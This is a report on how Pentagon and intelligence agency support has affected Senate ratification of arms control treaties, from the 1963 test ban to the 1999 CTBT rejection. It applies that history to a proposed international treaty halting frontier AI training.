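# Pentagon and Intelligence Agency Support as a Condition for Ratifying a Treaty to Halt Frontier AI

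## How the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies enter a treaty vote

The U.S. president negotiates and signs arms control treaties, in which states agree to limit their weapons or military activities. The president cannot ratify a treaty, and so bind the country to it, until two-thirds of the senators present approve it, which the Constitution calls "advice and consent." Before voting on an arms control treaty, senators usually hear from the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the intelligence agencies. The Joint Chiefs, the most senior officers in the Department of Defense, testify on the military risk of joining. The intelligence agencies judge whether the United States would notice if the other side cheated.

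How far these judgements have decided treaty votes is disputed. The question now matters for artificial intelligence because some researchers want governments to agree to halt the development of more capable frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) until stated safety conditions are met. If an international agreement to do this reached the Senate as a treaty, the officials assessing it would come from agencies that now use AI heavily.

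### From negotiation to the vote

The agencies are involved long before the Senate is. Officials from the State Department, the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the White House develop the US negotiating position through interagency review. They argue over what the country can safely offer, and the president decides what they can't agree on. New START, the 2010 treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, followed this process. Admiral Mike Mullen, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told senators that the conclusions of the Nuclear Posture Review, a government study of what nuclear forces the country needs, had informed the talks, as Garamone reported in *Mullen Calls Treaty Ratification 'Right Thing to Do'* (2010). So an officer who endorses a treaty at a hearing may well be endorsing terms his own staff helped shape.

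After a treaty is signed, the president sends it to the Senate with explanatory papers. For an arms control treaty, these must include a formal assessment of verification signed by the Secretary of State, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Congress will probably also receive an assessment from the intelligence agencies of how well they could monitor the treaty. This is typically a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint written judgement on a question, and it may arrive with the other papers or during hearings. Because estimates are usually classified, public debate over one tends to rely on summaries by people who have read it and already have a position.

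The Senate then holds hearings. The Foreign Relations Committee has jurisdiction over treaties and drafts the text the Senate will vote on. The Armed Services Committee examines the effect on US forces, and the Intelligence Committee examines monitoring, mostly in closed session. The Joint Chiefs testify before Foreign Relations and Armed Services.

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reduction* (2002) sets out the calendar for the Moscow Treaty, in which the United States and Russia agreed to cut their deployed strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 each. Presidents Bush and Putin signed the treaty on 24 May 2002, and the Senate received it on 20 June. Secretary of State Colin Powell testified on 9 July, and Defence Secretary Donald Rumsfeld and General Richard Myers, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, testified on 17 July. Outside experts testified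 on 23 July and 12 September, including a retired head of Strategic Command, the military command responsible for nuclear forces.

Joseph Biden, who chaired the committee, opened by noting that Powell's testimony would become part of the authoritative record of the treaty's meaning and legal effect. An administration witness at such a hearing is therefore both trying to win votes and establishing what the United States understands it has agreed to.

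*Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explains that the full Senate takes up a resolution of ratification rather than the treaty itself. Senators put their conditions in that resolution. In an account of the treaty power hosted on the U.S. Senate's website, Arthur Rynearson argues that because the Senate may withhold consent for any reason, it may also attach conditions to its consent.

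Amendments and most other motions on a treaty need only a simple majority, according to Riddick's Senate Procedure, the Senate's official manual, but the resolution of ratification needs two-thirds. With all 100 senators present, that means 67 votes in favour, and 34 opponents can defeat a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s, so a president needs votes from the other party. A general's or an intelligence chief's opinion is most likely to influence those senators, because they have little reason to take the president's word.

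A treaty can also fail without losing a vote. Riddick's Senate Procedure notes that a treaty, unlike other Senate business, stays before the Senate until senators act on it or send it back. The Senate returned numerous treaties in 1947 and 1952, and some of those it has returned dated from as early as 1910. Opponents can also prolong debate because, according to the Congressional Research Service, the ordinary cloture rule applies. It normally takes 60 senators to close debate, after which 30 hours remain. Even after a successful vote, the president can decline to ratify the treaty, since the Senate's consent permits ratification but does not require it.

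### What the law requires

Two statutes bring the agencies formally into this process. Neither gives them a veto.

Section 151 of Title 10, *Joint Chiefs of Staff* (U.S. Code, 2024), sets out the chiefs' role. The eight chiefs are the chairman, the vice chairman, and the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps, Space Force and National Guard Bureau. The chairman is the main military adviser to the president, the defence secretary, the National Security Council and the Homeland Security Council. If another chief submits a disagreement with the chairman's advice, the chairman must present it alongside that advice. Since a 2016 amendment, the other chiefs may also advise the president on their own judgement, provided they first tell the defence secretary and the chairman.

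Subsection (f) of section 151 matters most for the Senate. It allows any member of the Joint Chiefs to make recommendations to Congress about the Department of Defense "as he considers appropriate", after first informing the defence secretary, whose permission he does not need. On paper, then, a chief who thinks a treaty is dangerous can tell senators so against the administration's wishes, though serving under the president who signed it also constrains him. Section 151 does not mention treaties, and the chiefs appear at treaty hearings because committees want to hear them and administrations want to send them.

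The second statute is section 2577 of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, *Verification of compliance*, which was originally part of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act. It requires the Secretary of State to report to Congress on "the degree to which the components of such agreement can be verified". In doing so, the secretary must assume that the other side could use every concealment measure the agreement does not expressly prohibit, and could change its standard practices to make verification harder. The secretary must also report any significant loss of US ability to verify a treaty already in force. The chairman or senior minority member of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, or of its House counterpart, can request a similar report on a proposal still under negotiation.

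The concealment assumption is strict, so a treaty fares better in the assessment if it explicitly bans concealment. But the statute sets no minimum level of verifiability. It requires only a finding on the degree to which an agreement can be verified, and that degree can lawfully be low. Until 1999, the statute's opening words referred to ensuring that agreements could be "adequately verified"; Congress then deleted "adequately".

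The Moscow Treaty shows that the reporting duty does little to block ratification. At the first hearing, Biden said the treaty provided no new tools for verifying either side's compliance and asked why. The Senate still approved it the following March without a dissenting vote.

No law makes the support of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies a condition of ratification. The Constitution requires the approval of the president and two-thirds of the senators present. Anyone who calls agency endorsement a "prerequisite" is making a political claim, which has to be judged by evidence rather than by the text of a statute. The claim is that without the endorsement, enough senators would vote no to defeat the treaty, or that a president who expected this would never submit it.

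The claim also applies only to treaties in the constitutional sense, which need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. Presidents conclude many international agreements without one, some with the approval of simple majorities in both houses. In 2002 it was undecided for a time whether the Moscow accord would be a treaty, and Biden thanked Powell for having argued that it should be. An administration that wanted a halt but could not find 67 senators would have an obvious motive to look for another form of agreement, although the Senate has guarded its role in arms control and would probably resist.

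### Monitoring and verification

People often use "monitoring" and "verification" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about intelligence testimony. Intelligence agencies do the monitoring, which means gathering data relevant to an obligation. The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* says verification "involves a judgment, made at the political level" about whether a party is complying, so that task falls to policymakers.

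Mobile missiles are hard to count because they move. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) describes the special provisions for monitoring them in both START, the 1991 treaty with the Soviet Union, and New START, along with the treaties' rules on flight-test data and on-site inspections. If a treaty of this kind permitted 100 mobile launchers, US satellites might photograph 104, and analysts might judge with moderate confidence that four of them were training dummies. Monitoring produces the count and the confidence level. In verification, someone other than the analysts then decides whether the remaining doubt amounts to a violation, and whether a violation of that size is worth a confrontation.

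The satellites in this example are part of what treaties call national technical means, which are a country's own satellites, sensors and signals interception, used without the other side's help. Inspections and exchanged data supplement them. Better instruments reduce the doubt but don't remove the political step. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, and Compliance Resolution in US–Russian Arms Control*, found that the prospects for resolving compliance disputes under three treaties often depended more on political considerations than technical ones.

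Two statements about the same treaty can therefore seem contradictory and both be honest. An intelligence agency may have low confidence that it would spot a handful of hidden missiles, while a defence secretary may still call the treaty verifiable because so few missiles would not change the military balance. When a senator reports that "the intelligence community says we can't verify this", the first thing to find out is whether he means that some cheating could go undetected or that undetected cheating could change the military balance.

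### Officials who may disagree

"The Pentagon" and "the intelligence agencies" are shorthand for people with different bosses and different work, and their views on a treaty can diverge.

The defence secretary is a civilian member of the cabinet who speaks for the administration, so a senator learns little from his support for the president's own treaty but would learn a great deal from his refusal to support it. The chiefs are career officers whose advice is legally their own. When Mullen told the Foreign Relations Committee in May 2010 that New START was "the right thing for us to do", he spoke for all the service chiefs, which is a stronger signal than a chairman speaking alone. The combatant commanders, a separate group, run operations such as nuclear forces at Strategic Command or network operations at Cyber Command, and under section 151 the chairman consults them "as necessary". A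 commander knows exactly which of his war plans a treaty would affect, while a service chief has to think about budgets and forces a decade out.

On the intelligence side, the Central Intelligence Agency recruits human sources and supplies much of the analysis. The National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, is also part of the Defense Department. The Director of National Intelligence, a presidential appointee, oversees the agencies and issues the National Intelligence Estimates, in which agencies can record their dissent from the majority view. None of these bodies is responsible for saying whether a treaty is wise. A director may choose to say that it is, and that would be an endorsement. An estimate of how confidently the agencies could monitor compliance is not an endorsement, even when partisans on either side treat it as one.

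Retired officials are the freest to speak and the easiest to find on both sides. The outside witnesses on the Moscow Treaty included the retired commander, former defence secretary William Perry, former senator Sam Nunn and former arms control director Ken Adelman. Former officials bring experience and a title, but they have no current access to the war plans or the intelligence unless somebody gives it to them. The views of a list of retired generals also may not match those of the serving chiefs.

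### What a halt would prohibit

The most detailed text available comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards superintelligence (AI far exceeding human ability across nearly all tasks) as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published in November 2025, is a full draft of fifteen articles with commentary. It would commit every party not to develop superintelligence. Since nobody can say in advance which model would be superintelligent, most of the draft sets limits well below that level.

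The first limit is on training, the process that gives a model its abilities. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and any further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need prior approval and could use only methods on an approved list, while smaller runs would stay unrestricted. These limits are tight, since Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, used about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the ceiling.

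The second limit, on hardware, would require any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared and monitored facility. This limit is based on the training thresholds. Sixteen H100s running at a realistic pace need about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could therefore reach the monitored range of training fairly easily, but reaching the prohibited range would be impractical.

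That calculation assumes that training methods stay the same, but they have been improving. The draft cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and the small undeclared cluster could train it in a week. The draft's third and most contentious limit is therefore on research. It would restrict work on better general-purpose training methods, training across scattered sites, and more efficient AI chips and the means of making them.

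The treaty would still allow people to run existing models, companies to build specialised systems for medicine or self-driving cars, and chip production to continue under supervision.

The training ban has no military exemption, which is the important point for the Pentagon. Each party promises neither to conduct prohibited runs nor to permit them. The armed forces could keep using their existing models, but they would need special permission from the agreement's technical body to commission a more capable general-purpose successor above the ceiling. The draft does allow lighter monitoring at sensitive government sites, and it relies heavily on the parties' own intelligence agencies to detect cheating.

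Other clauses would give the chiefs more to testify about. A country that withdrew would have to give twelve months' notice and surrender or disable its large AI clusters during that period, so it would lose the capability it was leaving to regain. The draft also contemplates sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes against anyone building superintelligence in violation of its terms, which would give the armed forces a new mission. The governing council, initially the United States and China alone, could amend the agreement by consensus. The Senate might well respond with a condition requiring its consent to amendments.

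As of late November 2026, no such treaty is under negotiation. Scher and colleagues themselves wrote that the political will did not yet exist, and President Trump has since said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His administration also uses that word for AI in general, according to the US government broadcaster VOA. The closest thing to an agreement with Beijing is an unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi Jinping that humans must stay involved in military decisions made with AI. That understanding would not stop anyone from training a more capable model.

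## The view that the Joint Chiefs can stop a treaty

Some arms control scholars think the Joint Chiefs have something close to a veto over treaties. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Kreps, Saunders and Schultz wrote that the chiefs' backing is necessary for ratification, though not always sufficient. They reasoned that presidents have to keep these often sceptical officers on board, partly because of the signal the officers could send to senators. But they made the claim in passing and did not test it, because their model covers what presidents concede to legislators in exchange for treaty votes and leaves out the chiefs.

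Miller (1984), whom later writers cite on the Joint Chiefs, made the argument more fully in *Politics over Promise*. He asked why twenty-five years of arms talks had achieved so little, and he put a large part of the blame on American domestic politics. He was slightly more cautious than those later writers about the military's importance, writing that its support for agreements "probably is" crucial to ratification.

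Miller's explanation starts within the executive branch, long before any hearing. The Pentagon's job is to provide weapons and military options, and arms control takes some of them away, so few Pentagon offices gain from a treaty. An office that loses the argument can later take its complaint to Congress and the public. A president who expects this has reason to settle early, by changing his negotiating position or giving the office something it wants elsewhere. Jimmy Carter described this pressure in his memoirs. He expected a hard fight to ratify SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, so he relied on military support and had to keep the chiefs satisfied with the US negotiating position.

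Miller found that the chiefs had, in general, consistently supported ratification of the agreements presidents reached. The same reasoning explains this support without implying that the chiefs lacked power. On his account, they could support the agreements because they had already got what they wanted during the negotiations.

### The chiefs' terms for the 1963 test ban

The best-documented case is the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963. It banned nuclear test explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater, but left underground tests legal.

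The chiefs changed their position on a limited test ban twice in twelve months. They supported one when Washington and London first proposed a text in August 1962, according to *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63* by Goodby, a former official who worked on the negotiations. On 9 July 1963, six days before the Moscow talks opened, their chairman, General Maxwell Taylor, told the National Security Council that each of the chiefs now considered a limited ban contrary to the national interest. He asked for a review that would take account of the past year's developments. Defence Secretary Robert McNamara opposed the request, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk said the time for a review had passed. Five weeks later the chiefs endorsed the treaty, whose text followed the 1962 draft with two main changes.

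They gave their reasons on 12 August, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. They began by setting aside every position they had previously taken on a test ban. Then they listed four criteria:

- The Soviet Union must not have, or be able to achieve, a significant advantage in any militarily important area of nuclear weapons technology that the United States could not overcome under the treaty.
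- Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously harm the military balance.
- The United States must be able to withdraw without undue delay if it had reasonable evidence of a violation, or if its national interests were in danger.
- If the treaty did not fully satisfy the conditions on Soviet advantage and on cheating, it had to bring adequate compensating advantages elsewhere.

Nothing in this list depends on the physics of nuclear tests, so a future chairman could ask the same questions about a ban on training AI models. The last item is an escape clause, which the chiefs ended up needing.

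The chiefs believed that the Soviet Union led in very powerful weapons and in knowledge of their effects, that the two sides were about even in the middle range, and that the Soviets lagged somewhat in small weapons. If both sides obeyed the treaty, the United States could never catch up in very powerful weapons, while the Soviets could probably catch up in small ones by testing underground. Read literally, that finding means the treaty failed the condition on Soviet advantage. The chiefs softened it by saying that they had not previously regarded weapons of the prohibited size as important and that technology was only one part of military strength. They considered the United States clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war when they counted weapons and means of delivery.

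The chiefs' second worry was missile defence, in which the Soviets seemed to be ahead. The American system did not depend on atmospheric testing, so the chiefs did not expect the treaty to affect the imbalance much. Both sides could still build a defence, though not as good a one as they could have built with more atmospheric tests.

The chiefs assumed that the Soviets would test secretly whenever they could do so in reasonable safety. Illegal tests might teach the Soviets something about missile defence, anti-submarine warfare and the effects of weapons. To learn more about the most powerful bombs, they would have to test in outer space, which was expensive, difficult and risky. Tests in the atmosphere or underwater ran a fairly high risk of detection, depending on their size. The chiefs did not claim that US sensors would catch every test, but they concluded that whatever the Soviets gained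 by cheating would be a "relatively minor factor" in the military balance, provided the United States kept up adequate safeguards.

The Joint Chiefs were satisfied with the right to leave on ninety days' notice, but they worried that the Soviets would abandon the treaty and immediately run a large series of atmospheric tests. They may have had a recent precedent in mind, since Moscow had ended a three-year testing moratorium this way in September 1961.

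The chiefs acknowledged that the treaty had military disadvantages, but political considerations persuaded them to support it. They thought it might deepen the split between the Soviet Union and China, slow the spread of nuclear weapons and ease international tension, and they wrote that these possibilities offset the technological losses. These are judgements about diplomacy, and Rusk was at least as well placed to make them. Another group of officers could have accepted every finding about Soviet bombs and still recommended rejection, as the chiefs themselves had more or less done in July.

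The chiefs' most serious reservation was about Western morale. They feared that a treaty would create euphoria and that the United States and its allies would then lose the will to keep spending on defence. They supported ratification on condition that the government established adequate safeguards, which are measures a country takes on its own, within a treaty's terms, to reduce the risk of joining it. They asked for four: an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern weapons laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric testing promptly, and a better ability to detect violations and follow Soviet and Chinese nuclear work.

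### Why the chiefs came round

The treaty text does not explain the change between 9 July and 12 August. The negotiators in Moscow had dropped a clause allowing peaceful nuclear explosions in the three prohibited environments and agreed on wording for withdrawal, but neither step affected the comparison of Soviet and American bombs.

Reassurance helped win the chiefs' support. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, a guide to the department's published records, Rusk and the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, met the chiefs and told them that the treaty did not restrict the use of nuclear weapons in war. Goodby also describes the work of a navy captain, Edward Kline, inside the Pentagon as indispensable to gaining their support.

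The safeguards also mattered, and the White House had anticipated the chiefs' demand for them. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford 2003), a collection of declassified documents with commentary, includes a February 1963 plan for staying ready to resume tests. It was written by the Atomic Energy Commission, which built the country's nuclear weapons. Burr and Montford explain that the government needed such assurances to win over the chiefs and the weapons laboratories. The government had therefore been preparing for one of the terms the chiefs set in August for six months.

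Kennedy also wanted the three governments to reach an initial agreement before the chiefs gave their views in public. On a White House recording described in Fox News' *JFK speaks on nuclear test ban treaty in newly released tape*, he says that once the administration has made its case, Congress can hear anyone and the chiefs can discuss the military advantages and disadvantages. According to an archivist at the Kennedy library, Kennedy worried that criticism before then could derail the treaty.

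The hearings suggest that he had judged this well. Senators asked the chiefs whether they would have supported the treaty if the negotiators had not already initialled it. The Army, Navy and Marine chiefs indicated that the initialling had not decided their position. The president's commitment did change the answer of at least one chief, General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. LeMay said he thought he would otherwise have opposed the treaty, according to Time's *Defense*, a report on the hearings. He still saw net military disadvantages, but he was willing to go along.

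### Dissent, assurances and the vote

General Thomas Power, who led the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, told senators that the treaty was not in the country's best interests. He testified in a closed session of Senator John Stennis's Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee without warning the Pentagon's civilian leaders. Stennis said afterwards that Power doubted the United States could or would keep its nuclear superiority under the treaty, and regarded that superiority as the only thing deterring war.

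Scientists were also divided. Edward Teller, who helped develop the hydrogen bomb, told the Senate that signing the treaty had been a mistake and ratifying it would be a much bigger one. Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research, disagreed with him. The administration's main witnesses, including Taylor, McNamara, Rusk and the director of the CIA, had all testified in favour. Time found their case convincing but noted that it left some senators with doubts.

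Senator Thomas Kuchel, a California Republican, asked the chemist Willard Libby how a senator should decide when the Joint Chiefs approved of the treaty and other famous commanders did not. Libby told him he would have to make up his own mind. Military endorsement helps a senator most when the officers agree. Power's testimony shows how easily one commander can break that consensus, although in this case he could not defeat the treaty.

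Mike Mansfield and Everett Dirksen, the Democratic and Republican leaders in the Senate, then met Kennedy to seek assurance that he would honour the chiefs' safeguards. He gave it in a letter of 10 September, which also covered Cuba, East Germany and peaceful nuclear explosions. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2009) describes these assurances as instrumental in winning Dirksen's support, and with it the Senate's. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

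Some of the promises lasted longer than others. Underground testing became routine and greatly benefited the weapons programme. A Pentagon official said in 1971 that without it, systems such as the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles might have been a fraction as effective against defended targets. But President Ford reduced readiness for atmospheric testing to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress ended the funding in 1993. Burr and Montford estimate that by then the United States had spent between $1.6 billion and $3 billion on ships, aircraft, laboratories and staff for atmospheric tests it never held.

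The treaty might have survived hostile testimony from the chiefs, although Burr and Montford think such testimony would have doomed the administration's plans. With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes and got 80, so at least fifteen supporters would have had to vote the other way to defeat it. According to the State Department, administration officials had also reported on 21 July that most key senators supported it, four days before the negotiators initialled the text and three weeks before the chiefs issued their statement.

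On the other hand, senators who expressed support in July may have assumed that the chiefs would end up supporting the treaty. *John F. Kennedy and the Summer of Peace, 1963*, a Cambridge thesis on the ratification campaign, recounts that Kennedy told aides it would be close to miraculous to get the treaty through the Senate. The treaty also had wide public approval after years of campaigning against fallout, and the White House lobbied hard for it. Public approval, lobbying and the chiefs' support all favored ratification, so the size of the majority cannot show how much the chiefs contributed. The strongest evidence that they mattered is that Dirksen wanted their conditions met and could bring Republican votes.

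### The comprehensive ban that Kennedy gave up

The chiefs demanded an aggressive programme of underground tests, but Kennedy had sought a comprehensive ban on tests in every environment, including underground, since his first months in office. According to Miller, Kennedy settled for the limited treaty as a concession to the military, because he could not persuade the chiefs to support a comprehensive one and believed that he could not win the Senate without them.

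This matters more to the argument than the vote of September 1963, because here the chiefs would have stopped a treaty without a hearing.

There is good evidence that the Joint Chiefs' opposition frightened the administration. They had supported a draft comprehensive test ban in April 1961 and were lukewarm about another in August 1962, though they didn't object to it. In April 1963 they turned against a comprehensive ban. Instruments of the time could miss small underground explosions or fail to distinguish them from earthquakes, so the chiefs feared that the Soviets would test below the limit of detection while the United States obeyed the rules. They insisted that any treaty set a threshold below which the United States could legally test too. Better instruments would not have satisfied them entirely, because they also had an objection that applied to any test ban. Burr and Montford show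 that they argued the country needed energetic testing in all environments to achieve or maintain superiority.

In June, Kennedy's senior arms control advisers discussed whether to publish their latest comprehensive draft. They hesitated because the chiefs might criticise it before Congress and produce a "head-on collision". This record is stronger evidence than a memoir because the officials were considering possible military testimony as they decided what to do next, not explaining a failure afterwards.

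The rival explanation is that Moscow blocked the comprehensive ban. Seismographs could not always tell a nuclear test from an earthquake, so Washington wanted the right to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors in the Soviet Union. It had once asked for about twenty visits a year, but by January 1963 it had come down to eight to ten, and Kennedy had privately authorised his negotiator to accept five. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three and regarded anything beyond that as a cover for spying. He withdrew that offer when the final talks opened on 15 July. Harriman had arrived with instructions to seek the most comprehensive treaty he could get, but the withdrawal put a comprehensive ban out of reach.

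The Soviet refusal alone would have kept Kennedy from signing a comprehensive treaty in July 1963, even if every one of the chiefs had urged him to.

Miller's reading fits the previous winter better. Khrushchev's offer of two or three inspections was still open between December 1962 and the following spring, and Kennedy turned it down. Goodby reports that Kennedy believed the Senate would never approve so few after Washington had recently demanded twenty, and Goodby agrees. This was the kind of domestic obstacle Miller had in mind, and it stood in the way of a treaty Kennedy wanted.

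It is less clear that the chiefs were the obstacle. Their formal objection came in April, more than two months after the January talks on inspection numbers collapsed. Conservatives in both parties were attacking the administration's verification terms as too weak, and the government's own experts thought eight to ten inspections were necessary to deter cheating. The chiefs' known scepticism probably made both groups less willing to compromise. But Burr and Montford doubt that a compromise on the number of inspections would have been enough for a comprehensive ban, because the United States and the Soviet Union still disagreed about so much else. The fairest reading is that Khrushchev was making a comprehensive ban impossible, and that the chiefs helped to make it look hopeless within the United States.

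### Multiple warheads and landmines

Miller's second case comes from the talks that produced SALT I, the first US–Soviet agreements on long-range nuclear arms, signed in 1972. Engineers had learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. A ban on these multiple warheads would have prevented a large expansion of both arsenals. Without one, the number of deployed American warheads doubled between 1971 and 1980, and the Soviet number tripled.

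President Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, did not pursue the ban. Miller attributes this "in part at least" to strong opposition from Defence Secretary Melvin Laird and the chiefs, and to Nixon and Kissinger's belief that winning them over would take too much. His footnotes support the qualification that this was only part of the explanation.

The journalist Seymour Hersh supplied the evidence for military resistance. Gerard Smith, who negotiated for the United States, concluded with regret that Washington had never been willing to bargain seriously for a ban on multiple warheads, largely because the military had no interest in one. Kissinger acknowledged the Pentagon's passion for the new weapon, but in his memoirs he blamed the Soviets for preventing serious discussion. Both men had reputations to protect. Smith would not want to be seen as having lost a negotiation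 he could have won, or Kissinger as having passed up the most valuable limit on offer. They agree that the military wanted multiple warheads, but the case depends on whether Moscow would have negotiated a ban with a president who wanted one, and on that they disagree.

Even if Smith is right, the military had less than a veto. Nixon could have tried to meet its demands, however high, or overruled the Pentagon and risked the consequences in the Senate, but he did not want the ban enough to do either.

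President Clinton's public explanation for rejecting the convention banning anti-personnel mines raises the same difficulty. When he announced in September 1997 that the United States would not sign, he said he could not accept terms that would endanger American troops. He pointed to South Korea, where mines were part of the plan for stopping an invasion from the North. The chiefs had opposed a ban without exceptions, and Clinton had said he wanted to rid the world of these mines, so he may have been deferring to military advice. But a president who shared the chiefs' view, or who simply did not want a quarrel with them, would have given the same speech. Citing the safety of soldiers carries little political risk for a president, and it shifts responsibility for an unpopular refusal onto people the public trusts.

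### Counting treaties that never reached the Senate

The argument for a military veto rests mainly on these cases, but they are hard to interpret. If presidents avoid treaties that the chiefs would oppose, the Senate will mostly see treaties that the chiefs support. A long run of endorsements is therefore consistent with a veto, but it is equally consistent with the chiefs having none. Kreps and colleagues point out that appointments to the Joint Chiefs are political and that a president can often choose officers who think as he does. Chiefs chosen this way would endorse nearly everything put before them, even if they had no power to stop it.

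Abandoned treaty proposals might show which of the two theories is right, but nobody has a list of them, and a proposal can be dropped in a committee or by a president who never mentions it. Most would have failed anyway, because the other country was unwilling or the technology for checking compliance did not exist. The number attributed to the chiefs is therefore very large if it includes every abandoned proposal, and may be zero if it includes only those with no other reason to fail. The comprehensive test ban, the limit on multiple warheads and the landmine convention all fall between these extremes, and the evidence for each depends on how much of the private record historians have been able to read.

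A convincing case of the chiefs stopping a treaty would need records from the time showing that the president dropped it because of them, as well as evidence that he had wanted the treaty and that the other side would have accepted terms he found acceptable. The winter of 1962–63 comes closest, because the Soviets had made an offer and the president wanted a ban. But the records suggest that the Senate's likely reaction and the experts' advice on inspections mattered as much as the chiefs did.

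Clear evidence against this view would be a case in which a president sent the Senate a treaty over the chiefs' united objection and won. Such a case is hard to find, perhaps because, as Miller found, the chiefs generally supported what presidents signed. The Senate has rejected treaties the chiefs favoured, including a comprehensive test ban in 1999, but those defeats show only that military support is not enough to secure ratification.

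The record best supports the claim that the chiefs can shape a treaty's terms. In 1963 they obtained promises on testing, laboratories and monitoring, and Dirksen treated those promises as a condition of his vote. Their influence was greatest when the president was undecided or the other government was reluctant, because even a modest objection could then be enough. It was weakest once a president had made up his mind. Miller, who did as much as anyone to establish the case for military influence, wrote that shaping policy is "the President's game" if he and his advisers have the will and skill to take control of it. His first example was Kennedy in 1963. Taylor had asked for a review of the limited ban before the negotiators left for Moscow, but he did not get one.

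## The view that the president and party loyalty decide

People who hold the rival view agree that the chiefs nearly always endorse treaties, but they think this is because presidents choose the chiefs. In their view, senators vote according to their party and their existing opinion of arms control. Senators can quote a general's testimony in a speech, but it rarely changes their vote.

The best evidence for this view is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Joint Chiefs endorsed and the Senate rejected in October 1999, with 48 senators in favour and 51 against. According to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*, the Senate had not defeated a security treaty since the Treaty of Versailles, nearly eighty years earlier.

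### The 1999 test ban vote

The treaty banned all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty had left legal. President Clinton signed it in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later.

By then he had met the military's terms. In August 1995 he announced six safeguards, which the Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* lists in full. Several closely followed the chiefs' 1963 requests on laboratories, test readiness and monitoring. Another replaced underground tests with "stockpile stewardship", a programme of about $4.5 billion a year to check ageing warheads with computer simulations and non-nuclear experiments. Under the last, the president would be prepared to leave the treaty if the defence and energy secretaries could no longer certify an essential type of warhead as safe and reliable.

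The chiefs supported ratification on these terms. Their chairman, General Henry Shelton, told both armed services committees so in February 1999, according to a White House bulletin, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff call for prompt CTBT ratification*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Former chairmen John Shalikashvili, Colin Powell, David Jones and William Crowe, who had served under presidents of both parties, also backed the treaty.

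None of this got the treaty a hearing. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it a low priority and wanted the Senate to deal first with two other agreements, which Clinton had not yet submitted. All 45 Democratic senators wrote to him in July 1999 asking for hearings, and he refused. In September one of them, Byron Dorgan, threatened to obstruct the Senate's other business until it took up the treaty.

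Dorgan did not know that the opponents had been counting votes. Senator Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, had held staff meetings on the treaty as early as February, according to NTI, a non-profit organisation that works on nuclear risks. Over the summer he had former defence secretaries and former laboratory staff quietly lobby undecided Republicans. By the end of September he had 42 firm votes against, eight more than he needed. The Republican leader, Trent Lott, then surprised the Democrats by offering a vote within days. They had demanded one so loudly that it was hard to refuse, and many believed most Republicans were still undecided. On 1 October they accepted a schedule that bypassed the Foreign Relations Committee, allowed 18 hours of debate and limited each side to one amendment.

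Committees held three days of hearings, from 5 to 7 October. The White House complained that this was too few, as the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had received 23 days in committee and nine on the floor. Shelton, Shalikashvili and Defence Secretary William Cohen testified in favour on 6 October. James Schlesinger, a former defence secretary, told the same committee that confidence in American warheads would inevitably decline without underground tests, and that the stewardship programme would not be fully working for another ten years.

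At his committee's hearing on 7 October, Helms announced that four former directors of central intelligence opposed the treaty, including James Woolsey and John Deutch, who had both worked for Clinton. His list also included two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs, Thomas Moorer and John Vessey, and six former defence secretaries: Schlesinger, Caspar Weinberger, Frank Carlucci, Dick Cheney, Donald Rumsfeld and Melvin Laird. In the transcript, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Final Review of the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2000), Joseph Biden replies with a list of supporters that includes Shelton, the four former chairmen and another former intelligence director, Stansfield Turner.

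Helms also mentioned that Cohen, who was defending the treaty as Clinton's defence secretary, had strongly opposed it as a Republican senator. Cohen's reversal is a strong example of what this view describes, officials endorsing the position of the president who appointed them.

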